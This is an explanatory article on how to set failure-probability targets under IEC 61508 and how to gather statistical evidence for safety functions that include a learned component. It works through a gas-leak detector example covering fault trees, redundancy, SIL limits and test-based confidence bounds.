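# Failure probability targets and statistical evidence for safety systems with learned components

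## Safety targets and what a failure probability means

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with equipment that must act when something goes wrong, such as a trip that shuts down a reactor at high pressure, an interlock on a machine door, or a smoke alarm. In *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) distinguishes it from passive protection such as firewalls and dikes, which work without having to act. An active system must detect a condition, decide what to do, and act, and it can fail at any step. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the main standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and revised it in 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry, and the standards for process plants, machinery and railways build on it.

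A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a hazard arises. A demand is an occasion when the function is needed. In a hypothetical gas plant, a camera films the pipework, a trained model checks the images for leaks, and a controller closes a valve when the model detects one. The safety function is "close the valve on a gas leak", and each leak is one demand. The function depends on the camera, model, controller and valve, so it fails if the valve is stuck, even when the model detects the leak.

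A dangerous failure is one that leaves the plant without this protection, for example when the model misses the plume, the controller hangs, or the valve sticks. Closing the valve when there is no leak is also an expensive failure, but the measures below do not count it because it leaves the plant in a safe state.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that a function or component fails to act correctly on a randomly arising demand. For hardware that wears, this probability changes with time. Suppose the valve suffers hidden dangerous failures at a rate λ of one per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, every τ = 8,760 hours. At a time t after a test, the probability that the valve has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), or very nearly λt. It climbs from zero to about 0.0088, drops back at the next test, and climbs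 again, in a saw-tooth. The mean height of the saw-tooth is

average PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2 ≈ 0.0044.

IEC 61508 limits this average PFD (PFDavg in the standard). Testing the valve twice a year would halve the average, because a failure would go unnoticed for less time. As Lundteigen points out about shorter test intervals, the valve itself would be no more reliable.

A trained model does not corrode between tests, so its failure probability has no saw-tooth pattern. It fails when it misreads an image. This causes a small difficulty with definitions, because IEC 61508 defines the PFD as unavailability, the chance that an item is not in a state to do its job. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software statistics, applies this definition literally. Software that runs and gives a wrong answer is available, so its average PFD is zero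 however often it is wrong, provided that no demand arrives while it restarts. The chapter concludes that the standard's average PFD is a different quantity from the per-demand failure probability in a statistical trial. That seems to be a correct reading of the standard, but it is little use for setting a target, since the gas escapes whether the valve was stuck or the model missed the leak. From here on, PFD means the probability of any failure to act correctly on a demand, whatever the cause.

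The second measure is the dangerous failure frequency (PFH), the average number of dangerous failures per hour. The abbreviation comes from "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a phrase IEC no longer uses. Which measure applies depends on how often the function has to act. *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a guide from the testing and certification company Intertek, gives the standard's three modes. In low demand mode, demands come no more than once a year. In high demand mode, they come more often than that. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, as many machine controls and railway signalling systems do. A household smoke alarm is a low demand device even though its sensor runs continuously, because a demand occurs only when there is smoke.

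IEC 61508 sorts both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest:

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns correspond to nearly the same yearly failure rate when there is one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 0.01 then lets through 0.01 hazards a year, and a function with a PFH of 10⁻⁶ fails 0.0088 times a year. At other demand rates, a PFD alone can be very misleading. With one demand a day, a PFD of 0.01 would mean three or four failures a year.

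The lower ends of the bands limit how low a failure probability anyone may claim. They do not require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's first part, keeps the limit at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, on the ground that these figures represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. There is no SIL 0, so a function that fails more than once in ten demands does not qualify for any SIL.

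### Where the target of 0.01 comes from

For a low demand function the arithmetic is one multiplication:

frequency of unprotected hazards = demand rate × PFD.

Suppose the gas plant has 0.1 leaks a year (one in ten years), and its owner and regulator will tolerate 0.001 unprotected leaks a year (one in a thousand years). Then 0.1 × PFD must not exceed 0.001, so the PFD can be at most 0.01, which means the safety function may fail on at most one leak in a hundred. Engineers often quote the reciprocal of the PFD, here 100, as the risk reduction factor.

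Under the table, a value of exactly 0.01 belongs to SIL 1, and anything just below it is SIL 2. Lundteigen gets the same figure in a pressure-protection example and assigns SIL 2 as the more conservative choice, which is sensible for the gas plant as well. The target quickly becomes stricter as demands become more frequent or the tolerable frequency falls. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a tank sees excess pressure once in five years, and the tolerable frequency of an unprotected event is once in 10,000 years, so the required reduction is a factor of 2,000. A single function would need a PFD below 0.0005, which is SIL 3, unless a second protective system provided part of the reduction.

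The 0.01 applies to the whole chain from camera to valve, which has to share it out among its parts.

The multiplication can safely use a time-averaged PFD only if leaks occur independently of the equipment's condition. Frost that cracks a flange, for example, may also ice up the camera lens, in which case the detector performs worst when leaks are most likely. The formula therefore needs the PFD averaged over the conditions in which leaks actually occur.

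The plant's own history would provide little evidence of whether the function meets its target. Over thirty years, the plant would have three leaks on average. If the function just meets the target, the chance that any of them is unprotected is about 3%. If the function is ten times worse, with a PFD of 0.1, the chance is still only about 26%, so roughly three out of four such plants would operate for thirty years without an unprotected leak. Evidence that the target is met has to come from other sources, mostly deliberate tests.

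### Who decides what is tolerable

IEC 61508 provides a method for turning a tolerable frequency into a target, but it does not set the tolerable frequency. Countries and industries use different principles to set it.

British law uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the Health and Safety Executive wrote for inspectors of major-hazard sites and has since withdrawn, explains how the standard works. Above an upper limit, a risk is intolerable and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. Below a lower limit, up-to-date good practice is enough. In between, the operator must adopt every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 money and mentioned a suggested ceiling of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit.

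Under ALARP a numerical target is a limit on risk, and an operator that meets it may still have to reduce the risk further. Suppose that one unprotected leak in ten at the gas plant would kill a worker. If the target is exactly met, the expected number of deaths is 0.0001 a year, or 0.002 over twenty years, which the guidance would value at £3,300. A second camera for £50,000 would then be out of proportion even if it removed all the remaining risk. But the operator would have to make a £2,000 change that removed most of the risk, even though the function already meets 0.01, because that cost would not be out of proportion.

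*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several other principles, which set targets by comparison. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of new medical devices to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. A third principle, minimum endogenous mortality, forbids a new system to add significantly to the natural death rate of the population group where that rate is lowest. For the gas plant, equivalence might mean that the camera has to match the fixed gas sensors it replaces. Dong and colleagues found no generally accepted practice for systems with learned components, and thought average human performance was the most promising yardstick for many of them. That yardstick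 is a reasonable starting point for driving or diagnosis, which people now do, but it helps less where no human performs the function or nobody has measured how often humans fail at it.

### Random and systematic failures

The valve and the model in the example fail in different ways, and the difference is basic to IEC 61508. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time through physical degradation, such as a corroded spring or a burnt-out relay. The failure rate over many valves may still be quite stable, which is why the λ in the calculation above is meaningful. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design or training whenever a triggering input arrives. The IADC Lexicon entry *Random Failure*, which reproduces an ISO definition for the drilling industry, states that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once its conditions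 hold. If the leak detector was never trained on a white plume against snow and misses one such image, it will miss that same image every time, and replacing the camera with another of the same type will not help.

All failures of software and of trained models are systematic in this sense. The draft third edition states that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it permits a claim that a function achieves its target if the developers have met all the standard's requirements. Those requirements cover how people specify, write, check and document the system, and they are stricter at higher SILs. A conventional SIL 2 claim therefore rests on a calculation for the hardware and a record of good practice for everything else. According to Lundteigen, one reason the standard has levels as well as numbers is that a programmer cannot work out from a PFD which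 techniques to use.

For a trained model the second support is weak, because much of the prescribed practice assumes a written specification and code that a person can review. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. The draft third edition sorts AI software into technology classes. It allows the first class outright and the second only with further requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For the third class, the draft's scope mentions only the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the new edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

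If process evidence is not enough to support the claim, the claim must depend more on measured failure rates. This assumes that a deterministic model can have a failure probability, which some engineers dispute.

### The operational profile

Any such probability depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs or demands that the system will face in use. For the leak detector, the profile describes how leaks are distributed across daylight and darkness, weather conditions, sizes, positions and backgrounds. The PFD is the average probability that the function fails on a leak, with each kind of leak weighted by its share of all leaks.

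Suppose the function fails on 0.2% of leaks in clear daylight, 1% at night and 10% in fog. At a site where 70% of leaks happen in clear daylight, 25% at night and 5% in fog, the PFD is 0.0014 + 0.0025 + 0.0050 = 0.0089, which meets the target. At a coastal site where the shares are 65%, 25% and 10%, the same equipment has a PFD of 0.0013 + 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0138 and misses the target, although the model is unchanged. A statement such as "the detector has a PFD of 0.009" is therefore incomplete without the profile.

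Dong and colleagues present the misclassification probability per input as an extension of the PFD to classifiers. It is the chance that a classifier is wrong on one input drawn from the operational profile. The two numbers are not interchangeable, because a camera takes many images of one leak and many more of no leak, and some errors, such as false alarms, do not endanger anyone.

### No failures observed, and a low failure rate proven

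Suppose the engineers stage 50 test leaks, drawn at random from the operational profile, and the function closes the valve every time. The true PFD is still almost certainly not zero, and 50 successes do not show that it is below 0.01. A function with a PFD of 0.03, three times too high, passes one test with probability 0.97 and all 50 independent tests with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or about 0.22.

A confidence bound states what the result does establish. To find the 95% upper bound, look for the PFD at which a run of 50 successes would have a probability of only 5%:

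(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The system completed the test without a failure. If its true PFD were above 0.058, the chance of that result would be less than one in twenty. The engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is at most about 0.058, which is nearly six times the target.

The 95% means that if bounds are computed this way over many experiments, using the matching formula for those with failures, at least 95% of the bounds will be at or above the true value. This does not imply a 95% probability that this particular detector's PFD is below 0.058. That probability requires a prior, which states how plausible different failure rates were before anyone staged a leak.

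## Dividing the system target among components

The gas plant's safety function fails if the camera has failed, the model misses the leak, the controller hangs or the valve sticks. Engineers draw this kind of reasoning as a fault tree. The event they want to prevent, here "gas leak not isolated", is at the top. Basic events, the failures of single parts, are at the bottom, and logic gates connect them to the top event. An OR gate's output event occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's occurs only if all of them do. The gas plant's tree has a single OR gate with four basic events under it.

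If the four parts fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₄ on a demand, the probability at the top is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄.

The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice any leak on which two parts fail. It is an upper limit even if the parts are not independent, since the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, justify using the sum for sensors, logic and valves that are independent and highly reliable. They also advise adding a separate term for any single event that would disable the whole function, such as loss of the power supply.

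Engineers use the same sum to calculate the PFD of the function from an estimate for each part. They also use it in reverse, subtracting the known parts' contributions from the target of 0.01 and treating the remainder as a budget for the part they know least about. In the gas plant, that part is the learned detector, meaning the model with its pre-processing and post-processing.

### The hardware's share and the detector's remainder

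The camera and the valve both wear, so each has an average PFD of λτ/2, the mean of λt over a test interval of τ hours. The formula can also be derived from downtime. A failure occurs in a given interval with probability λτ and is equally likely at any moment, so it leaves the part out of action for half the interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that the standard also derives its formulas from mean downtimes.

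λ includes only unnoticed failures. If the camera's picture goes black, an alarm can report it within seconds, and the failure then adds only its rate multiplied by the repair time to the failure probability. Failure rates come from manufacturers' certificates or from collections of operating data such as SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), and they can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A later section works out how this uncertainty affects the system claim.

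With yearly tests (τ = 8,760 hours), the leak example gives:

- camera, λ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour: PFD 0.00088
- valve, λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour: PFD 0.0044
- controller: PFD 0.0001, taken as given

The hardware uses about 0.0054 of the 0.01 target, which leaves about 0.0046 for the detector. So the detector may miss at most one leak in about 215.

A part's budget usually depends on what the part can achieve and what improving it would cost. An equal split would have given each part 0.0025, which the valve could not meet with a yearly test and which is 25 times what the controller needs.

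The detector does not wear, so the λτ/2 formula does not apply to its budget of 0.0046. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on the statistics of software, treats the probability that software fails on a demand as constant over the product's service life. On that view, the budget means that the detector may miss at most 0.46% of leaks.

Engineers can easily leave causes of failure out of such a budget. The camera's 0.00088 covers a broken camera but not a working one with frost on its lens. Unless the engineers add frost to the tree as a separate basic event, the detector's 0.0046 has to cover it, along with leaks that the model recognises too late for the valve to help.

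### Two valves where one is enough

The valve accounts for nearly half of the target, so it is the obvious part to improve. If the owner installs a second valve in the same pipe, closing either one stops the gas, so the basic event "valve sticks" becomes an AND gate with two inputs.

If the valves fail independently and technicians test both on the same day, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)². Averaged over the interval, this is

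(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3 ≈ 0.000026.

Multiplying the two averages gives (λτ/2)² = (λτ)²/4 ≈ 0.000019, which underestimates the probability of a double failure by a factor of 4/3. Even if the valves are independent at every moment, their failure probabilities rise and fall together. Both climb from near zero just after a test to 0.0088 just before the next one, so most of the risk of a double failure comes late in the interval.

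The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), on the effects of proof testing, derives the correction for any number of parts. For N parts of which one suffices, the product of the averages is too low by a factor of 2ᴺ/(N + 1), which is 2 for three parts and more than 5 for five. The product is too high if technicians test the two valves six months apart. Each valve is then tested halfway through the other's interval, and the true average is 5/6 of the product.

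The correction disappears when one of the two parts has a constant failure probability. Suppose a conventional gas sensor backed up the learned detector. With a constant q for the detector and λt for the sensor, the average of the product is q × λτ/2. This accounts only for how the failure probabilities change over time. Whether the two miss the same leaks is a separate question, and it is much harder to answer when both channels are learned.

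### Common causes and the beta factor

Two valves of the same type in the same pipe will not fail independently. Dirt in the gas can jam both, and a technician who misadjusts one will probably misadjust the other. Engineers usually account for this with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a part's failures that disable all the redundant parts together. The model splits the failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ for independent failures, which do harm only if they coincide, and βλ for common-cause failures, which disable both valves at once. In the fault tree, the common cause is a new basic event that goes directly into the OR gate at the top, bypassing the AND gate.

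For two parts tested together, The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) volume on fault-tolerant systems gives

PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

With β = 0.1, the pair of valves has a PFD of 0.000021 + 0.000438, or about 0.00046, which is nearly ten times lower than a single valve's. The detector's budget therefore rises from 0.0046 to about 0.0086. By the formula for a test without failures, showing at 95% confidence that the detector meets the larger budget takes about 350 staged leaks instead of about 640. A second valve may well be cheaper than the 290 additional leaks.

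About 95% of the remaining 0.00046 comes from common-cause failures. A third valve would remove only about 0.00002 of the total, because the common-cause term does not depend on the number of valves. Halving β, for example by using valves of different designs, would remove about 0.0002, ten times as much. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly put the common-cause share at about 87% for a group of three parts of which two must work, with the same failure rate, test interval and β.

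So the result depends almost entirely on β, which is usually the least well-supported number in the calculation. A plant may see too few double failures in its lifetime to measure β directly. The draft third edition of the standard's Part 6, circulated by IEC in 2025, estimates β by scoring a design's defences against shared causes. According to The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), people typically take the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. That errs on the safe side, but it hides the benefit of a design whose channels really differ.

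Testing the valves six months apart also helps. A common-cause failure disables both valves, so the next test of either one can reveal it. If technicians who find one valve failed also check the other, the common-cause term halves and the pair's PFD falls to about 0.00023.

### Failures that the yearly test does not find

All these figures assume that a test finds every hidden failure, which is often untrue for valves. In The 61508 Association's worked calculation, a typical test that closes the valve, times it and inspects it covers 85% of failures. In the other 15%, the valve closes but gas still leaks through it, and finding this requires a separate leak test.

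Failures outside the test's reach accumulate until somebody replaces or overhauls the valve. If that happens every ten years in the gas plant, the single valve has a PFD of

0.85 × λτ/2 + 0.15 × λ(10τ)/2 ≈ 0.0037 + 0.0066 = 0.0103.

The valve's PFD alone now exceeds the target for the whole function, so the function would miss its target even with a perfect detector. With two valves and the same imperfect test, the pair has a PFD of about 0.0011, which leaves about 0.0079 for the detector. The table compares the options.

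| Valve arrangement | PFD of valve or pair | Left for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| One valve, yearly test | 0.0044 | 0.0046 |
| One valve, half-yearly test | 0.0022 | 0.0068 |
| Two valves, yearly test on the same day | 0.00046 | 0.0086 |
| Two valves, yearly tests six months apart | 0.00023 | 0.0088 |
| One valve, yearly test that finds 85% of failures | 0.0103 | nothing |
| Two valves, yearly test that finds 85% of failures | 0.0011 | 0.0079 |

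Even a perfect valve would only reduce the failure probability to 0.0090, so improving this part of the system beyond adding the second valve would help little.

An example from The 61508 Association shows how much such assumptions matter in a realistic design. The example is a function that protects a pipeline against high pressure, using three pressure sensors of which two must agree, duplicated logic and two valves. The sensors contribute 0.000236 to the probability of failure, the logic 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105, for a total of 0.00129. Adjusting β for the group of three sensors and allowing for imperfect tests raises the total to 0.00339. This lowers the calculated risk reduction factor from 777 to 295 for the same equipment.

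Repairs can also use up the budget. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of parts with the same failure rate and test interval as these valves and a repair time of one month. If the plant keeps running with both parts isolated while either is being repaired, repairs add 0.00146 to the PFD, about three times the 0.00046 calculated above for hidden failures. They add nothing if the operator stops the plant during repairs. Whether the system meets its target therefore depends partly on an operating rule that is not in the design drawings.

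### The standard's separate limits on architecture

Under IEC 61508, a SIL 2 claim requires more than a summed PFD below 0.01. The standard also limits the SIL that engineers may claim for a hardware arrangement, whatever PFD they calculate. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Architectural Constraints* that without such limits, an overly optimistic failure rate could justify an overly simple design. The PFD formulas are optional because the annex that contains them is informative, and Iddir (2024) stresses in *Probability of failure of the safety function* that engineers may use other methods, such as fault trees.

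The limit for each subsystem depends on three properties. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous failures that the subsystem can suffer and still do its job, so it is 0 for one valve and 1 for two. The type is A for simple parts with well-understood failures and dependable failure data, and B for everything else. The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

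safe failure fraction = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU),

where λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λ_DU of dangerous failures that stay hidden. The highest SIL that a subsystem may claim is then:

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 | Type A, tolerance 1 | Type B, tolerance 0 | Type B, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | none | SIL 1 |
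| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The valve assembly in The 61508 Association's example has failure rates of 3.9, 0.4 and 2.1 per million hours, which gives a safe failure fraction of 67%. If such a valve counts as type A, one is enough for SIL 2. Lundteigen and Rausand note that smart sensors are often type B. If the camera is type B and has a safe failure fraction of 85%, it can be used alone only up to SIL 1. The gas plant would then need a second camera for SIL 2, even though a single camera's PFD of 0.00088 is far below the maximum the target allows.

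A safety function's SIL is that of its weakest part, so a function whose hardware reaches SIL 2 but whose software has evidence for only SIL 1 is a SIL 1 function.

Critics of these rules point out that a detected failure is safe only if somebody acts on it in time. The safe failure fraction can also be a poor way to compare products because it is relative. A device with nine safe failures and one hidden dangerous failure per million hours scores 90%, while one with half a failure of each kind in the same period scores 50%, although it fails dangerously half as often. The standard offers an alternative route that doesn't use the fraction, but it requires extensive field data and a stated confidence level. Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether such prescriptive rules may give false comfort, but still consider them useful for preserving good practice.

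The rules are of very little use for a learned detector. The detector has no hourly rates of safe and dangerous failure from which to compute the safe failure fraction. Running the same model on two computers would raise the hardware fault tolerance to 1, but both copies would miss the same plumes.

### From hazard to basic event in an underwater vehicle

The leak example started with a simple chain of four parts. In a real autonomous system, someone first has to work out which failures of the learned component matter and how they lead to harm. Dong and colleagues did this for an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, cables and similar assets. They ran the vehicle in a simulator, with a neural network detecting objects in the camera images.

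Dong and colleagues began with the mission's requirements, which were to inspect every key asset, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from assets and dock safely. They then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team goes through a design and uses standard guide words, such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value", to ask what would happen if each flow deviated from what was intended. Dong and colleagues applied the guide words to the data that pass from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. Under "wrong value" they recorded misclassification as a cause, and erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection as consequences. Their proposed remedies included acoustic guidance, a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects, and a rule to keep the greatest safe distance when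 the classification is uncertain.

Remedies may introduce new safety requirements, so the team repeats the study until it finds no new ones. A companion paper, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), adapts the method to systems with learned components by analysing them at three separate levels and then linking the levels. Applying the adapted method to underwater vehicles produced new guide words, as well as causes and remedies specific to machine learning.

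A HAZOP table does not convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore first wrote out a chain of events from cause to consequence for each hazard, and each chain became one path in a tree. In the tree they published, the top event is the loss of a safe distance to an asset. Misclassification of the asset is a basic event, with three intermediate events between it and the top event. Gates join this path to others, such as those for failures in the rest of the software and hardware.

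From there the arithmetic is the same as in the gas plant. The engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the basic events, or start from a tolerable probability for the top event and divide it among the basic events. Because many divisions would satisfy the same target, Dong and colleagues recommend trying several and checking how sensitive the top event is to each part. If the classifier cannot meet its share, developers can retrain it or improve other parts of the system so that its share can be larger.

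Dong and colleagues did not complete the calculation because they had no target for the whole system. They preferred to base one on human performance, which here means the performance of divers and of people who steer remotely controlled vehicles, but they found that a lack of data could prevent this. They urged manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting it. They also estimated how often the classifier is wrong, but without a system target no one can say whether that rate is low enough. Classification would also get only part of the failure probability allotted to the vehicle's object detector, which must also locate objects, detect them in time and track them. Dong and colleagues left the reliability arguments for those three functions to future work.

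## Whether software and trained models have a failure probability

The gas plant's fault tree adds a failure probability for the learned detector to those of the camera, controller and valve. Many safety engineers would object that the detector has no such probability. A fixed program always gives the same output for the same input, so the detector fails with probability 1 on an image it misses and with probability 0 on an image it reads correctly, which seems to rule out a figure like 0.0046.

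Trained models, like written code, are nearly always deterministic. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unaltered edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that people often call the outputs of AI systems probabilistic although the algorithm is deterministic. A few models draw random numbers while they run, but the dispute over whether software has a failure probability does not depend on them.

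### The randomness is in the inputs

The usual reply is that nobody chooses the input. Before a leak happens, no one knows whether it will come at night, in fog or against snow, so the image that reaches the model is random even though the model's response to it is not. Let Q(x) be the probability that the operational profile gives to input x, and let w(x) be 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. The failure probability is then

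p = Σ Q(x) w(x),

which is the total share of demands that fall on inputs where the model is wrong.

Ordinary software also has a failure probability. A hotel booking program that mishandles 29 February always fails on that date, which comes up once in 1,461 days, so its probability of failing on a randomly chosen day is about 0.0007. The same program has a failure probability of zero at a beach hotel that closes for the winter, because the hotel takes no bookings for that date.

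For the leak detector, suppose that only five kinds of image can occur, and compare a plant in a valley with one in the mountains:

| Image of the leak | Model's result, every time | Share of leaks, valley | Share of leaks, mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plume against pipework, daylight | detected | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Plume against pipework, night | detected | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Plume in fog | detected | 0.046 | 0.130 |
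| Plume against snow | missed | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| Plume against low sun | missed | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The second column involves no chance. In the valley p is 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004, within the detector's budget of 0.0046. In the mountains it is 0.018 + 0.002 = 0.020, more than four times the budget. Adding the hardware's 0.0054 gives the whole function a PFD of 0.0094 in the valley and 0.0254 in the mountains, so the same model meets the target of 0.01 only in the valley.

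The errors could realistically occur on rare backgrounds, such as snow. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become more common. The report's example is a medical imaging system trained on patients of a university hospital and then installed in a hospital that treats veterans or a rural population. It also mentions a classifier that relied heavily on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

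In practice nobody can evaluate the sum directly. Even a small greyscale image, 640 by 480 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, has so many possible versions that their number runs to about 740,000 digits. Engineers have to estimate p by drawing inputs from the profile and counting the errors. The draws have to be fresh ones. Running one image a thousand times amounts to a single test, because w(x) never changes. (A later section covers how many draws a claim needs, and the conditions that Annex D of IEC 61508-7 sets for such testing.)

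### How far the reply goes

Determinism does not really distinguish software from hardware. Someone who knew every flaw in a valve spring's metal and every future load on it could predict the day it will break. Engineers give the valve a failure rate because they lack that knowledge. They likewise don't know what background the next leak will appear against, and they usually don't know which backgrounds cause the model to miss a leak. The reply therefore seems to succeed on this point, and p is a valid probability.

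Valves also fail at different times, so a company with many plants sees something close to the average rate, whereas every copy of the detector misses the same plumes. If the estimate of p is too low, it is therefore too low at every plant. Software failures can also cluster in time. If snow covers the ground for a month, the detector has the same weakness for every leak that month. Such clustering matters little at a plant with one leak in ten years, but a lot for a function with several demands a day.

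The formula also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to make the model fail. A person who wanted to hide a leak could look for an image that the model misses, so a failure probability of 0.004 applies only to accidental leaks. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers, and the National Academies put the best accuracy on a well-known benchmark of deliberately altered images at not much more than 70%.

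### Why the usual practice avoids the number

The opposing practice rests on more than the determinism argument. IEC 61508 controls software by setting requirements for how people develop it. The 2025 draft of Part 3, the software part of the third edition, grades the required techniques by "systematic capability", a scale from 1 to 4 that parallels the SILs. But a team that follows the techniques for level 2 has not measured a PFD below 0.01. The link between development rigour and PFD is a convention based on engineering judgement about what good practice achieves.

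In civil aviation, regulators accept DO-178C as guidance for airborne software. It sorts software into levels by how serious its failure would be, and sets objectives for each level. It states that developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate for it, and that safety assessors cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates.

There are good reasons for this policy. When a reviewer finds a fault in written code, the sensible response is to remove it, and estimating how often it would have caused trouble adds little. An estimate might even do harm, if a team allowed a failure probability of 0.001 left a known fault in place because its trigger was rarer than that. Testing also takes too long to establish the rates required. Aviation allows a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. Showing such a rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would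 take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years, so any software failure rate in an aircraft's fault tree would in effect be a guess.

All of this assumes that people can get the number of faults close to zero by other means. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes the traditional safety argument as proof that a system operates deterministically and does so safely across all its functions. According to the guidance, there is a gap between the methods developers use for systems with AI components and those the standards recommend, and developers are expected to fill it with alternative safety arguments.

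A National Academies report concludes that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that designers must account for this. The data specify what the component should do, but no data set covers every combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. Formal proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Verification is therefore "forced to rely on testing", including tests to estimate error rates.

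Developers also cannot remove a model's faults one at a time, as they do with code. TR 5469 notes that training data added to reduce one risk can change how well the model handles the others. For example, adding data to improve the detector in snow might make it worse in fog.

Conventional practice in effect assigns software a failure probability of zero in the fault tree's sum and relies on good development to make that nearly true. This is defensible for a few hundred lines of reviewed code, but it would be plainly wrong for a detector known to miss one leak in 250. The case for giving trained models a failure probability therefore depends less on philosophy than on how large their error remains after good development.

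### Charging a model's errors to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, make one of the few concrete proposals for a conventional safety assessment. Braband worked for the rail company Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They note that a SIL depends on the consequences of failure, so an assessor can set it without examining how the control system works. An AI system therefore gets the same target as any other. They propose meeting this target by analysing the model mathematically and giving it part of the budget that the standard reserves for random hardware failures.

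Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. For each class the number follows a normal distribution. The rule is to answer "right" if the number is above a threshold z. Suppose the dangerous error is to call a left object right. If left objects have mean m and standard deviation σ, that error has probability

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developers do not know m and σ and have to estimate them from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe replace both with pessimistic confidence bounds. Each bound has a probability γ of being wrong. If both hold, the classifier fails with probability at most α. If either is wrong, which has probability at most 2γ, the worst case is that the classifier always fails. The total is at most α + 2γ.

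For SIL 1 the PFD limit is 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allocate 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's share into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. With a sample of 100 left objects, the threshold then has to be about 2.56 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. If the estimates were exact, the classifier's error would be only 0.5%, a tenth of the algorithm's 5% budget. This margin is needed because 100 examples leave so much uncertainty about m and σ. With 1,000 examples the threshold can be at 2.13 standard deviations, where the error would be 1.6% if the estimates were exact.

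The weak point is the assumption of a normal distribution, which Braband and Schäbe themselves say nobody can take for granted. At SIL 1 the assumption is of little benefit, because 146 independent left objects classified without an error would support the same 0.05 under any distribution. At SIL 4, where the whole function may have a PFD of at most 0.0001, the assumption would replace more than 400,000 such tests. The claim would then depend on the far tail of the assumed distribution, where the developers would have no data.

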